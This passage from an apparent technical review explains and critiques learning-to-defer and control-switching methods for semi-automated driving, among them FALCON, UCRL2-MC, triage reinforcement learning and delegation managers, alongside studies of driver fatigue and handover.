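FALCON treats the session as a constrained decision process. The state is the current case and the workload count, and FALCON looks for the policy that gets the most cases right over the whole session while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. It learns by trial and error on simulated sessions. If the person's share rises above the upper limit, a penalty on deferring grows until the share comes back down. If the share falls below the lower limit, a second penalty, on not deferring, grows until it comes back up.

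Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, using simulated people. They averaged each system's accuracy over every level of coverage, from giving the person every image to giving the machine every image. On CIFAR-100, FALCON scored 74.0, against 71.0 for the best earlier method. On the other three sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When the simulated people tired unusually fast, a pattern FALCON had not specifically trained on, it scored 71.7 on CIFAR-100, against 67.5 for the best alternative.

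These simulated people tired exactly as FALCON assumes, which gives it an advantage over methods that assume no tiredness. The policy receives the number of cases the person has handled but not the person's results, so it can't tell an exhausted person from a typical one who has handled as many. FALCON also assumes that cases the machine handles don't tire the person and that nobody recovers during a session.

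### What a system misses once it stops deferring

A system that tracks a driver's results can detect when the driver gets worse, because it is still deferring to them. Recovery is harder to detect. Suppose a driver misreads two junctions and the car stops deferring. The driver then drinks a coffee and becomes more alert, but the last recorded result is still a mistake, and the car won't collect a new one until it defers again. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather results.

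Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build such tests into the method. Their system keeps learning while in use, from a group of experts who come and go and whose abilities change. After each decision it finds out only whether the action it chose was right, so it has to try other actions from time to time. At decision $t$, it sets aside its own preference with probability

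$$\gamma_t=\min\{\tfrac12,\;t^{-1/3}\}$$

and picks at random from all the possible answers and available people. This probability is 10 per cent at the 1,000th decision and 1 per cent at the millionth.

Dang and colleagues compared the system's total loss over $T$ decisions with that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. They proved that, under certain conditions, the expected gap grows no faster than in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the gap per decision shrinks towards zero. They also tested a version of the system on 100,000 news stories with three simulated experts. Each expert initially knew two topics perfectly, but their specialities and availability changed during the test. The experts the system consulted were usually right, which suggests it kept up with the changes.

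A shrinking average is not enough for safe driving, because over a million decisions this schedule would still make about 15,000 choices at random. If the options are "brake", "continue" and "defer to the driver", the machine would brake or continue at random in two-thirds of those cases.

A car could explore only by handing over control, but that is risky too. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of decisions and a drowsy driver in 5 per cent, each trial handover raises the chance of a mistake by 4 percentage points. A few trials also reveal little, because even a drowsy driver gets most decisions right. Trials on easy roads would be safer, but a driver who copes on an empty motorway may still make mistakes at roadworks.

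### Tired from having nothing to do

FALCON's assumption that the machine's work places no burden on the person seems wrong for driving. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) studied 23 people in a prototype automated car on a test track. Each took three 17-minute rides: driving by hand, supervising the car at Level 2, and riding at Level 3, where the car would warn them if they had to take over.

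People reported a lower mental workload at Level 3 than in either of the other rides. They also felt 0.8 points sleepier on a standard sleepiness scale than when driving by hand, a small to moderate difference. Scalp electrodes recorded matching changes from manual driving to Level 3, with more alpha activity, a brain rhythm that researchers often link with fatigue, and less theta activity, which they link with mental effort.

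The alpha result has another possible explanation. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019) describes research suggesting that alpha activity can rise because a monotonous drive demands little attention, without any loss of mental ability. Figalová and colleagues didn't test how well people drove after the automated ride, so their study gives no error rate for a deferral rule to use.

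Longer rides seem to have a stronger effect. *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulator experiment that people were more fatigued after 50 minutes of automated driving than in an initial period of manual driving. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. They were less fatigued when they did a memory task during automated driving, so a human model may need to account for what the driver is doing as well as how long the machine has been driving.

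Manual driving is tiring too. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, had 28 people do two one-hour drives in a simulator, one manual and one partly automated. Signs of fatigue increased over time in both drives, but were greater overall with automation. Fatigue showed in brain activity earlier than in driving behaviour, which suggests that a system relying on the driver's mistakes would detect it late.

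Some of the effect may appear too quickly to be fatigue. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, point to earlier reports of performance problems after only a few minutes of automation. They propose that having too little to do, or underload, reduces attention separately from fatigue. A model of the driver might need to treat the two differently, because an underloaded driver could become attentive again as soon as there is something to do, while a tired one may need rest.

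None of the three deferral methods has been tested with drivers. The time-dependent rule carries over to driving, since the comparison is the same whatever makes the person's accuracy change, but the learned curves do not, because they describe people labelling pictures. FALCON's workload count would still be at zero after an hour of automation, so the system would wrongly treat the driver as completely fresh. A version for cars would need to count time spent under automation as well as time spent driving, and allow for recovery. It might then have the person drive part of an easy motorway, even though the machine is slightly better there, to keep them alert for the roadworks.

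### Asking the driver a question

A car can also check on the driver without giving up control. In *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues designed a system in which the car keeps driving but asks the person to identify an object it can't recognise. They call this a perception hand-off. In an example from the longer technical report by Pant and colleagues, the car asks the driver to identify a partly hidden stop sign. It may ask even if it has already recognised the sign, to find out whether the driver is paying attention and to draw their attention back to the road.

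The driver's attention is a hidden state, which the car can only estimate from the answers. Let $b(s)$ be the probability the car gives to attention level $s$. In simplified form, after a question $a$ and a response $o$, the car updates it to

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

where $T$ is the chance of moving from one level of attention to another and $O$ is the chance of that response at the new level. Suppose the car gives a 30 per cent chance that the driver is attentive, and a question rouses 40 per cent of inattentive drivers. The question alone raises the estimate to 58 per cent. If attentive drivers give a quick, correct answer 60 per cent of the time and inattentive ones 20 per cent, such an answer raises it further, to 81 per cent.

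Pant and colleagues fitted their model to data from 39 people who played a ten-minute web game. The players watched a car from above and had four seconds to identify certain objects on the road. During part of the game they also had to do sums, which made them 364 milliseconds slower on average and reduced their share of correct answers by 7 per cent. While they were doing sums, a question about one object made them 154 milliseconds (7 per cent) faster to answer about the next object ten seconds later. The earlier question did not significantly increase the number of correct answers, and it had no detectable effect when players weren't doing sums.

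The researchers then used the fitted model to simulate a driver and trained a policy to decide when to ask extra questions. They rewarded the policy for prompt, correct answers and penalized it slightly for each extra question.

| When the car asks extra questions | Necessary questions answered correctly (%) | Extra questions per necessary question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.8 | 0 |
| At random | 95.4 | 1.48 |
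| When it estimates that attention is low | 95.9 | 2.90 |
| When the learned policy chooses | 98.2 | 0.83 |

The 5.4-point gain over asking no extra questions comes entirely from simulation, where the driver behaved exactly as the policy's model predicted. The game with real players supports only the claim that a well-timed question can speed up a distracted person's next answer.

Such questions could still reduce the blind spot in deferral. The car already knows the right answer, so it can check the driver's reply immediately, and a wrong reply does no harm because the machine is still driving. Coyne and colleagues' memory task gives some reason to expect that questions would also help drivers stay awake. But the players in the web game were busy with sums, whereas a driver may be sleepy after an hour of automation. The players also never had to steer, and a driver who can name a stop sign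 might still be slow to find a way through the cones.

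## Choosing when to switch control during a drive

A deferral rule has to account for later decisions, because whoever drives now determines where the car will be when the next decision comes. Similarly, a car asks its driver to name a stop sign partly to speed up the driver's next answer.

Suppose a lorry is parked in the middle lane at the roadworks, two steps ahead of the car. The penalty is 0 for clear road, 2 for the grass verge and 10 for a near-collision. On the next step, the machine would stay in the middle lane, for a penalty of 0. The person has seen that the cones leave no way out further on, so they would pull onto the verge at once, for a penalty of 2. A rule that compares only the next step's penalties picks the machine. One step later, the car reaches the lorry, for a penalty of 10, and by then the person couldn't avoid it either. Over both steps, the total penalty is 10 if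 the machine drives and 2 if the person drives.

Comparing the drivers moment by moment can also make control switch too often. If they are almost equally good, small changes in the estimates would pass control back and forth every few seconds, and each handover demands extra attention from the person.

### Adding up the cost of a drive

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team via 2-Layer Markov Decision Processes*, tackle both problems by looking for the rule with the lowest expected cost over a whole drive. Their paper is the published version of *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*. In a drive of $L$ steps, let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, $d_t$ the driver and $a_t$ the driver's action. The total cost is

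$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[c_e(s_t,a_t)+c_c(d_t)+c_x(d_t,d_{t-1})\big]$$

The designer has to choose three costs. The environment cost $c_e$ covers what happens on the road, such as running onto the verge. The control cost $c_c$ applies to each step that a particular driver is in control, so raising it for the person makes the machine drive more. The switching cost $c_x$ applies when control changes hands. It depends on the old driver and the new one, so the designer can set a higher cost for handing control to the person than for taking it back.

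Suppose the person's driving at roadworks saves 2 per step compared with the machine's. Using the person costs 0.5 per step and each switch costs 1. The car has to switch twice, once to hand over and once to take control back, so a stretch of $n$ steps saves

$$2n-0.5n-2=1.5n-2$$

Handing over for one step loses 0.5, for two steps gains 1 and for three steps gains 2.5, so it is worthwhile only for stretches of two steps or more. If each switch carried a penalty of 3, the roadworks would have to last at least five steps for handing over to be worthwhile.

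The same costs determine who should drive between two sets of roadworks. Switching to the machine and back to the person costs 2 in total, while keeping the person in control costs 0.5 per step and using the machine costs nothing. If both drive equally well on the clear road in the gap, the person should therefore keep driving through any gap shorter than four steps.

### Working backwards from the end

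To find the best rule, Balazadeh and colleagues start at the end of the drive and work backwards, a standard technique called dynamic programming. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards when the car is in state $s$ and $d$ drove the step before. If the system knows how each driver behaves and how the road responds, then

$$v_t(s,d)=\min_{d'}\Big[c_c(d')+c_x(d',d)+\sum_a p_{d'}(a\mid s)\Big(c_e(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d')\Big)\Big]$$

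Here $p_{d'}(a\mid s)$ is the chance that driver $d'$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that this action leads to state $s'$. For each driver, the formula adds the charges for using and switching to that driver, the average cost of the driver's action, and the average cost of the rest of the drive from the resulting state. After the last step, the remaining cost is 0.

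In this example, roadworks last two steps and are followed by a long clear stretch. At the roadworks, the machine's driving costs 2 per step and the person's costs nothing. On the clear stretch, neither makes mistakes. The other costs are the same as before. The clear stretch costs 0 if the machine is already driving and 1 if the person is, because control has to switch back to the machine. The table gives the cost of the rest of the drive for each choice.

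| Step | Who drove before | Cost if the machine drives | Cost if the person drives | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second roadworks step | Machine | 2.0 | 2.5 | Machine |
| Second roadworks step | Person | 3.0 | 1.5 | Person |
| First roadworks step | Machine | 4.0 | 3.0 | Person |
| First roadworks step | Person | 5.0 | 2.0 | Person |

The person should drive the first step, regardless of who was driving before. At the second step, control should stay with whoever has it, so a car that failed to hand over at the start of the roadworks shouldn't hand over halfway through. A rule based only on the road cannot make this distinction, because the road is the same whoever is driving.

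### Separating the driver from the road

A new car starts without a model of its driver's behavior or an exact model of how the road responds, so it has to learn both while driving. Balazadeh and colleagues make this learning easier by dividing each step into two layers. In the switching layer, the rule selects the person or the machine to drive, and that driver takes an action. In the action layer, the car moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the action but not on who took it.

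Suppose steering left at the wet roadworks makes the car slide into the cones one time in ten, and steering right never does. The person steers left 80 per cent of the time and the machine 30 per cent, so the person hits the cones 8 per cent of the time and the machine 3 per cent. A general-purpose learning algorithm would estimate these two collision rates separately, each from one driver's record. With two layers, the system uses every left turn by either driver to estimate the one-in-ten risk, and the only thing it has to learn separately for each driver is how often they steer left. If a new driver steers left half the time, the system can calculate that they will hit the cones 5 per cent of the time, without waiting for them to hit any.

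The estimates start from counts. If the person has acted in a certain state 50 times and steered left 40 times, the estimated chance of steering left is 80 per cent. If there are no records, the algorithm assumes every action is equally likely. This requires a record of each driver's actions, so it wouldn't work for a system that can observe only the results.

### Giving unknown drivers the benefit of the doubt

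Counts from a few drives may be far from the truth. The algorithm, called UCRL2-MC, therefore surrounds each estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the probabilities that the data have not yet ruled out. For driver $d$ in state $s$, the set contains every policy $p_d$ for which

$$\sum_a\big|p_d(a\mid s)-\hat p_d(a\mid s)\big|\le\beta,\qquad \beta=\sqrt{\frac{C}{\max(1,N)}}$$

where $\hat p_d$ is the estimate from the counts, $N$ is the number of times the driver has acted in that state, and $C$ grows slowly as the drives add up. The algorithm builds similar sets for the road's responses.

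Before each drive, the algorithm plans as if the most favourable probabilities in every set were true. Suppose steering left is the safe action, the algorithm estimates that the person does so 60 per cent of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.4. The algorithm can then move at most 20 percentage points from "right" to "left", so it plans as if the person steers left 80 per cent of the time. With about four times as many observations, $\beta$ falls to 0.2 and the optimistic figure falls to 70 per cent.

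Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. Either the favourable guess is right and the car has found a good driver for that state, or the handover produces data that correct the guess. The algorithm therefore tries out drivers without the random choices that the online method of Dang and colleagues makes.

This optimism is worrying in a real car. The less data the system has on how someone handles a busy junction, the more favourable its assumption about them, so it may give them control there to collect data. The adaptive rule of Tailor and colleagues did the reverse, leaving nearly every case to the machine when the person was unknown. A manufacturer could restrict UCRL2-MC to roads where both the person and the machine have passed a minimum test, but the system would then learn nothing about how the person drives on harder roads.

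Balazadeh and colleagues measure regret, the total extra cost during learning compared with the best switching rule. If the best rule has an average cost of 5 per drive and the current rule has an average cost of 7, a drive adds 2 to the regret. They prove that, with high probability, regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps driven. Four times as much driving then roughly doubles the regret and halves the average extra cost per drive. This limits the average over many drives, so a single early handover could still have a very high cost.

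The basic model also assumes that each driver's actions depend only on the current state and aren't affected by switching. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that their results still hold if the system keeps two estimates for each person, one for when they have just taken over and one for when they were already driving. Someone who needs several steps to get used to the road would require several such estimates. Tracking tiredness too would add states, and the system would need more data to cover them.

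### A simulated road with three lanes

Balazadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane road. The road is made of squares, and the chance of each kind of obstacle depends on the traffic.

| Traffic | Clear road, cost 0 (%) | Grass, cost 2 (%) | Stone, cost 4 (%) | Car, cost 10 (%) | Average cost per square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Light | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
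| Heavy | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 2.8 |

A drive lasts ten steps. At each step the car moves forward one row, and the driver chooses to go left, straight on or right. The state consists of the traffic level, the square the car is on and the three squares it could reach next. The other cars don't move, so heavy traffic here means many stationary cars.

The machine driver had learned on roads that started with no traffic, where it was close to optimal. The human driver was a short formula that misjudges the penalty for each of the three squares ahead by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, and picks the square whose penalty seems lowest. This simulated person chooses grass over clear road about 24 per cent of the time, but chooses a square with a car over clear road only about once in 5,000 times. They are therefore careless about small hazards but reliable in traffic, where the machine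 is weak.

After about 3,000 drives, the system was letting the machine drive on quiet roads and switching to the person as traffic increased. This test applied a penalty of 0.2 for each step the person drove and 0.1 for each switch. When the researchers set both penalties to zero, the system gave the person control more often in heavy traffic.

Those penalties are very low. Handing over for one step and taking control back adds a total penalty of 0.4, a fifth of the penalty for driving onto grass. The system could therefore call on the person for almost any improvement, and the test is little guide to how it would behave if handovers were themselves dangerous.

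The proof does not explain how the system learned so quickly. The simulation has about 1,900 states, so 3,000 drives of ten steps visit each state only 16 times on average. With the proof's constants and a 90 per cent guarantee, the algorithm would need to observe a driver more than 40 times in a state before the confidence set ruled anything out.

### Sharing road data between drivers

Balazadeh and colleagues compared UCRL2-MC with UCRL2, the general-purpose algorithm it builds on. UCRL2 treats the choice of driver as a single action and does not separately estimate the road. With one person and one machine, the two algorithms had comparable regret over 20,000 simulated drives. The growth of regret slowed over time with both algorithms, whereas regret grew at a constant rate when a person or machine drove alone.

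For a single pair, the proven limit on regret is actually looser for the new algorithm. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $|D|$ the number of drivers and $T$ the total number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

$$L|S|\sqrt{|A|T}\ \text{ for UCRL2-MC}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L|S|\sqrt{|D|T}\ \text{ for UCRL2}$$

so UCRL2-MC has the higher limit when there are more actions than drivers, as in the simulation.

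The advantage of two layers appears when many drivers use similar roads. With $N$ pairs of a person and a machine, each driving $T$ steps, the limits become

$$L|S|\sqrt{|A|NT}+NL\sqrt{|A||S||D|T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad NL|S|\sqrt{|D|T}$$

The first term for UCRL2-MC comes from learning the road. It grows only with the square root of $N$, because every pair contributes to the same estimate. The second term comes from learning the individual drivers, which each pair has to do separately, but this term is much smaller when there are many states. With the simulation's three actions, two drivers and roughly 1,900 states, the formulas give UCRL2-MC a limit about a quarter higher than UCRL2's for one pair, but less than half of UCRL2's for ten pairs. This comparison is only a rough guide because the formulas omit constants.

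The simulation results matched the formulas. Balazadeh and colleagues paired the same machine with each of ten simulated people, whose misjudgements ranged in size from almost zero to twice as large as before. Across 5,000 drives per pair, the version that shared road data had much lower regret than UCRL2. It also did so with 100 pairs on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer tries to move upstream.

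A manufacturer that collects data from millions of cars could use UCRL2-MC to learn a personal switching rule for each driver without relearning the road each time. This depends on the cars responding alike, and a loaded van doesn't brake or steer like an empty hatchback. UCRL2-MC also requires a finite list of states and actions, and a camera image has far too many possible values for the algorithm to count how often each one occurs. When the researchers increased the number of actions from 2 to 16 on RiverSwim, its regret relative to UCRL2 got worse, although the two stayed on a similar scale.

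### Training the machine driver as well

UCRL2-MC takes the machine driver as given. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) trains the machine together with the deferral rule. It uses neural networks instead of counts, so the system can respond to states it has never encountered.

Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including everything that happens afterwards. If $\pi_M$ and $\pi_H$ are the machine's and the human's policies, the expected cost of giving control to each of them is

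$$Q(s,M)=c_c(M)+\sum_a\pi_M(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,H)=c_c(H)+\sum_a\pi_H(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)$$

and the rule gives control to whichever has the lower cost. In the example of the parked lorry, staying in the middle lane costs 0 at first but 10 in total, so with no control charges $Q(s,M)$ is 10, $Q(s,H)$ is 2 and the person should drive. Unlike the total cost in Balazadeh and colleagues' work, these formulas include no charge for switching. A handover counts against the person only if it makes them drive worse.

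Training starts offline, using recordings of a human driving alone. One network, the critic, learns to estimate the costs, and a second, the actor, is the machine driver. This stage is safe because nobody has to ride with a half-trained machine. However, the recordings contain only what the person did, so the algorithm has to reweight them, much as Gao and colleagues did with records of human decisions.

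In a drive, the weights also have to reflect how the car reached each state. If the person and machine together would reach a state more often than the person alone, that state should count for more. The algorithm therefore carries a running weight along each recorded drive:

$$M_t=d_t+\varrho_{t-1}M_{t-1}$$

Here $d_t$ is 1 if the machine would be in control and 0 if the person would, and $\varrho_{t-1}$ is the probability of the previous action under the new arrangement divided by its probability when the person drove alone. If the machine would be in control throughout and the ratio is 3 at every step, the weight grows from 1 to 4, then 13, then 40, so a few unusual drives can dominate the training.

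The theory behind this stage assumes that the person sometimes takes each action the new arrangement might take. The simulated person in the tests seems to break this assumption, because they always choose the square that appears to carry the lowest penalty and pick at random only to break ties. Recordings of their driving would contain no examples of accepting a small penalty now to avoid a larger one later. For part of the calculation, Straitouri and colleagues also gave the algorithm the simulated person's true action probabilities, which a manufacturer would have to estimate.

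In the second stage, the person and machine drive together in the simulator, and both the machine and the deferral rule keep learning. The machine updates its policy only on steps when it has control. The rule also chooses the less promising driver occasionally, about 5 per cent of the time at first, to keep testing its estimates. This stage can correct for changes in human driving that cannot appear in recordings of someone driving alone.

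Training also takes a lot of driving. The offline stage used 60,000 simulated drives of 20 steps, and the joint stage used up to 200,000 more. If a step lasted one second, the joint stage would take a real person up to about 1,100 hours, or three years at an hour a day. A manufacturer would probably have to do most of the training with a simulated driver and then make smaller adjustments for each owner.

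### Three pairs of flawed drivers

Straitouri and colleagues used the same kind of three-lane road, with the same costs, but let the machine see six rows ahead, while the simulated person considered only the next step. In each scenario, the person, and usually the machine too, was blind to particular obstacles and treated them as clear road.

| Scenario | The person misses | The machine misses | Charge per step |
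|---|---|---|---|
| Different weaknesses | Cars | Grass | None |
| Person wants to keep control | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the machine |
| Person is distracted by switching | Grass always, cars at the moment of switching | Stone | 1 for the person |

In the first two scenarios, the jointly trained pair had a lower average cost than either the person alone or a machine trained to drive alone. When the person and the machine had different weaknesses and there were no charges, the machine drove about 45 per cent of the time. When the person wanted to keep control, the machine drove about 25 per cent of the time and mainly took over to avoid danger, such as a car the person hadn't noticed.

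The drop from 45 to 25 per cent suggests that a penalty on machine control can leave most of the driving to the person while still using the machine for protection. But the two figures are hard to compare directly because the machine in the second scenario could also detect grass. That presumably made it useful more often, so the penalty may have had a larger effect than the drop suggests.

In the third scenario, switching control distracts the person, who then drives worse. Straitouri and colleagues compared their method with a version that kept training the deferral rule but left the machine unchanged after the offline stage. The two performed about equally in the first two scenarios, but their method did better in the third.

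The two versions behaved differently in a simulated drive with a stone in the middle lane and a car in the right lane of the same row. The version with the fixed machine gave the person control because the machine couldn't detect the stone, but the person, distracted by the switch, would overlook the car. The rule thus risked a cost of 10 for hitting the car to avoid a cost of 4 for hitting the stone. The jointly trained version had adapted to the distraction and left the machine in control.

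The person's distraction lasts exactly one step and always has the same effect, which makes it easy to learn. A real driver may need several seconds to take in the road, and that time could vary between handovers. Straitouri and colleagues measured average costs on 1,000 test drives per scenario, but trained each method only once. Retraining the same network can give a different result, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

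### Uncertain roads and slow handovers

Both of these methods treat a switch as instantaneous and the current state as known. In *Optimal switching policy between driving entities in semi-autonomous vehicles*, van Wyk, Khojandi and Masoud (2020) look for the switching rule with the lowest expected safety cost for a trip. They include a short period of extra risk after each switch because a person who hasn't been driving may have lost track of the road. One version of their model also relaxes the second assumption. In it, the car can observe the danger of the road only partly and has to estimate it from the evidence, as Pant and colleagues' system did with the driver's attention.

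In heavy rain, the car might estimate a 30 per cent chance that a stretch of road ahead is flooded. Handing over early exposes the person to the risk of a switch that may be unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave too little time to hand over. Van Wyk and colleagues used numerical experiments to compare their rules with leaving one driver in charge for the whole trip. They also examined what happens when the person or the machine misjudges how dangerous the road is.

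A handover can also involve a series of decisions. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, by Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, uses a high-level plan for the drive and a more detailed model for the small steps of passing control, again without assuming that the car can observe everything. The paper also sets out what such a system needs in order to guarantee that whoever is in control can always act competently. UCRL2-MC doesn't guarantee this, since a high enough switching cost only makes a bad handover less likely.

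Control can also be shared by degrees. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) designed a system that learns how much autonomy it should have in each situation, based on its own record, the feedback people can give and the burden of helping. Their experiments covered delivery robots and automated driving. A car using this system might ask for approval before overtaking on an unfamiliar road, and stop asking once it had overtaken safely many times.

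A hand-written switching rule can work better than a learned one. *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, used a simple simulation in which sensors could fail and the car could leave its operational design domain. The project trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each choice, to decide who should drive. The network did worse than a hand-written decision tree. The project attributed this to combining the learning method with a reward based on intuition, since the rule had to balance several aims. Any system that minimises a total penalty has the same weakness, because poorly chosen penalties can produce a rule that achieves the lowest total but works badly on the road.

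### What real drivers have tested

The experiments on UCRL2-MC and the two-stage method used only simulated human drivers. Balazadeh and colleagues list tests with real people as future work, and add that a practical system might need to model people's reaction times and let them switch control themselves. Straitouri and colleagues also call for experiments in a real application. Nobody appears to have tested either method with real drivers since, although several studies have tested related systems.

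Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, studied how the machine should hand control to the driver when it has to give it up. In a simulator experiment with 32 drivers, sharing control during the takeover improved safety overall. But when another vehicle braked suddenly, sharing control increased the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. The switching cost may therefore need to depend on the driver and on how urgent the handover is.

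Another simulator study, *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), tested a route planner that accounts for the driver's trust in the car. Eleven people took the route it chose, and eleven took a route planned without regard to trust. All of them could switch between manual and automated driving at any time, so the planner influenced the conditions for switching, but the driver decided when to switch.

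The closest tests on real roads come from MEDIATOR, a European research project that ran for four years from May 2019. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, its system monitors both the driver and the automation, and a decision module helps to pass control to whichever is fitter to drive. Learning to defer has the same aim, though a system can also pursue it with hand-written rules.

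*Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the system for the project, which the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV coordinated. Participants preferred the system to the baseline, although they needed clearer icons and warnings. They particularly liked its proposals to increase the level of automation, and strongly agreed that they would use automation more if their own car made such proposals. Using it more would make driving safer only if the automation drove better than they did at those moments, and their preferences don't show whether it did. In a further study in Sweden, seven professional drivers tried different configurations of a prototype with a higher level of automation. The researchers examined how reliably the prototype detected the automation's status and whether its decisions and messages were well timed.

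## Learning to delegate from outcomes alone

The two-layer method has to learn how often each driver would steer left or right in each state before it can choose between them. A car could skip that step and learn only from how each drive turns out after it picks a driver. If the car keeps getting too close to other traffic when its owner drives at night, the machine should do the night driving, whatever mistake the owner is making.

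Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, call the deferral rule a manager. Their manager learns from the state, the driver it picked and the state that followed, without access to the driver's individual actions. It can therefore combine drivers who have different actions available. In their grid tests, some drivers moved one square at a time and others two or three.

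That manager picked a driver at every step, which is impractical in a car. *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023), a driving study by the same researchers, points out that a manager choosing at random could pick the right driver by chance if it switched often enough, but that few people would accept such unpredictable handovers.

### A manager that waits for trouble

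*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) therefore lets the current driver continue until the car goes too fast for that stretch of road, comes too close to another vehicle or crashes. A crash ends the drive. After either of the other violations, the manager picks a driver based on the scene, and may keep the current one. It gets no information about what has happened since its last choice.

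Let $b^{d}_{jk}$ be the probability that, if driver $d$ takes over in state $j$, the manager next has to look at the scene in state $k$. The best driver is the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_k b^{d}_{jk}\,\big[R+\gamma V(s_k)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $V(s_k)$ is the expected value of continuing from state $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight. Suppose that in each second on the approach to a junction, the person has an 8 per cent chance of getting across and a 2 per cent chance of coming too close to another car. The person then ends up too close in 2 cases out of 10. If both chances are 5 per cent for the machine, it ends up too close in half of all cases. The manager can learn the difference between 20 and 50 per cent without knowing how either of them brakes.

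The paper proves that standard learning methods find the best choices when the list of states is finite. The driving tests used continuous positions and speeds, so the proof doesn't cover them.

At the end of each drive, the manager receives the reward

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}]-\tanh\Big(\delta\sum_x \rho_x c_x\Big)$$

where $\rho_x$ measures how often violation $x$ occurred and $c_x$ is its cost: 5 for speeding, 20 for coming too close and 75 for a crash. The function $\tanh$ squeezes any positive total into the range from 0 to 1, so a completed drive always scores above zero and a crash always scores below it. The paper lists $\delta$ as 300, but multiplying by 300 would push the penalty almost to 1 after nearly any violation, so the researchers presumably divided by it. In that case, and if $\rho_x$ is a simple count, a completed drive with four speeding violations and two close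 approaches scores $1-\tanh(60/300)$, or 0.80. The same record ending in a crash scores −0.42.

This reward doesn't penalize switching drivers. The penalty for a violation is the same whether or not the manager then changes the driver, so the manager learns to avoid violations, and handovers become rarer only as a result. Every choice in a drive also gets the same final reward. A sensible early choice is therefore penalized for a later crash, and the manager needs many drives to learn which choices mattered.

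### Drivers who overlook different cars

Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager in a two-dimensional simulation of a crossroads without traffic lights. The car had to turn left, turn right or go straight on while two other cars crossed the junction. The other cars gave way only when they were following it. The car's path was fixed, so drivers chose only whether to speed up, slow down or hold their speed, and they made this choice ten times a second.

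The simulated human and the machine driver followed the same rules for reacting to traffic and differed only in which cars they noticed. A distracted human noticed none. At night, the human noticed every car in the headlights, but the chance of noticing a car outside them fell with its distance $x$ as $e^{-x/\tau}$. If the chance is 50 per cent at 20 metres, it is 25 per cent at 40 metres. In fog, the chance fell this way in all directions. To imitate a fault in computer vision, the researchers made the machine miss cars of a certain colour about a quarter or a third of the time.

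The measure of performance was the share of 250 test drives in which the car reached its goal in time without a collision. When one driver made no errors, the manager learned to rely on that driver, and the team did about as well as that driver alone. When both made errors, the team usually did at least as well as the better of the two. The largest gains came from pairing a human at night with a machine that missed certain colours.

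| Manoeuvre | Gain over the better single driver (%) | Gain over a manager choosing at random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 54 | 110 |
| Left turn | 175 | 187 |

In the paper's abstract, the 187 per cent figure is the gain over the best single driver, but in the detailed results it is the gain over random choice. Either way, gains this large are possible only with very poor drivers. A success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so if the team succeeded 2.75 times as often as the better driver, that driver must have failed in at least 63 per cent of left turns. Real drivers and machines fail at a junction far less often, which leaves much less room for improvement.

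*Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), by the same researchers, tested how close the manager came to the best possible result on small grids with squares to avoid. Each score was the length of the route plus the number of times the manager had to step in. The manager matched the calculated minimum in 38 of 72 combinations of grid, drivers and safety distance, and its average score was never more than 3 points above the minimum. Some of the gap came from cautious drivers who took long detours. The manager can only choose who drives, so it can't shorten the route when both drivers are cautious.

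Waiting for a violation may also leave the new driver too little time to stop. The simulated drivers treat 10 metres as the minimum safe distance, and the manager's limits are similar. At the simulation's top speed of 9.5 metres per second, the car needs about 25 metres to stop, so a new driver who took control 10 metres from a stationary car would hit it. At the speeds allowed for turning, 10 metres is enough, but only because the simulated human takes over instantly.

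### Doing without a human model

Learning from outcomes avoids much of the work of building a model of the human driver. The designer sets limits on speed and distance, and nobody has to record the right answer for each situation or decide which of the driver's actions were mistakes. The method also suits a manufacturer that buys its driving software from another company and can't inspect how that software makes decisions.

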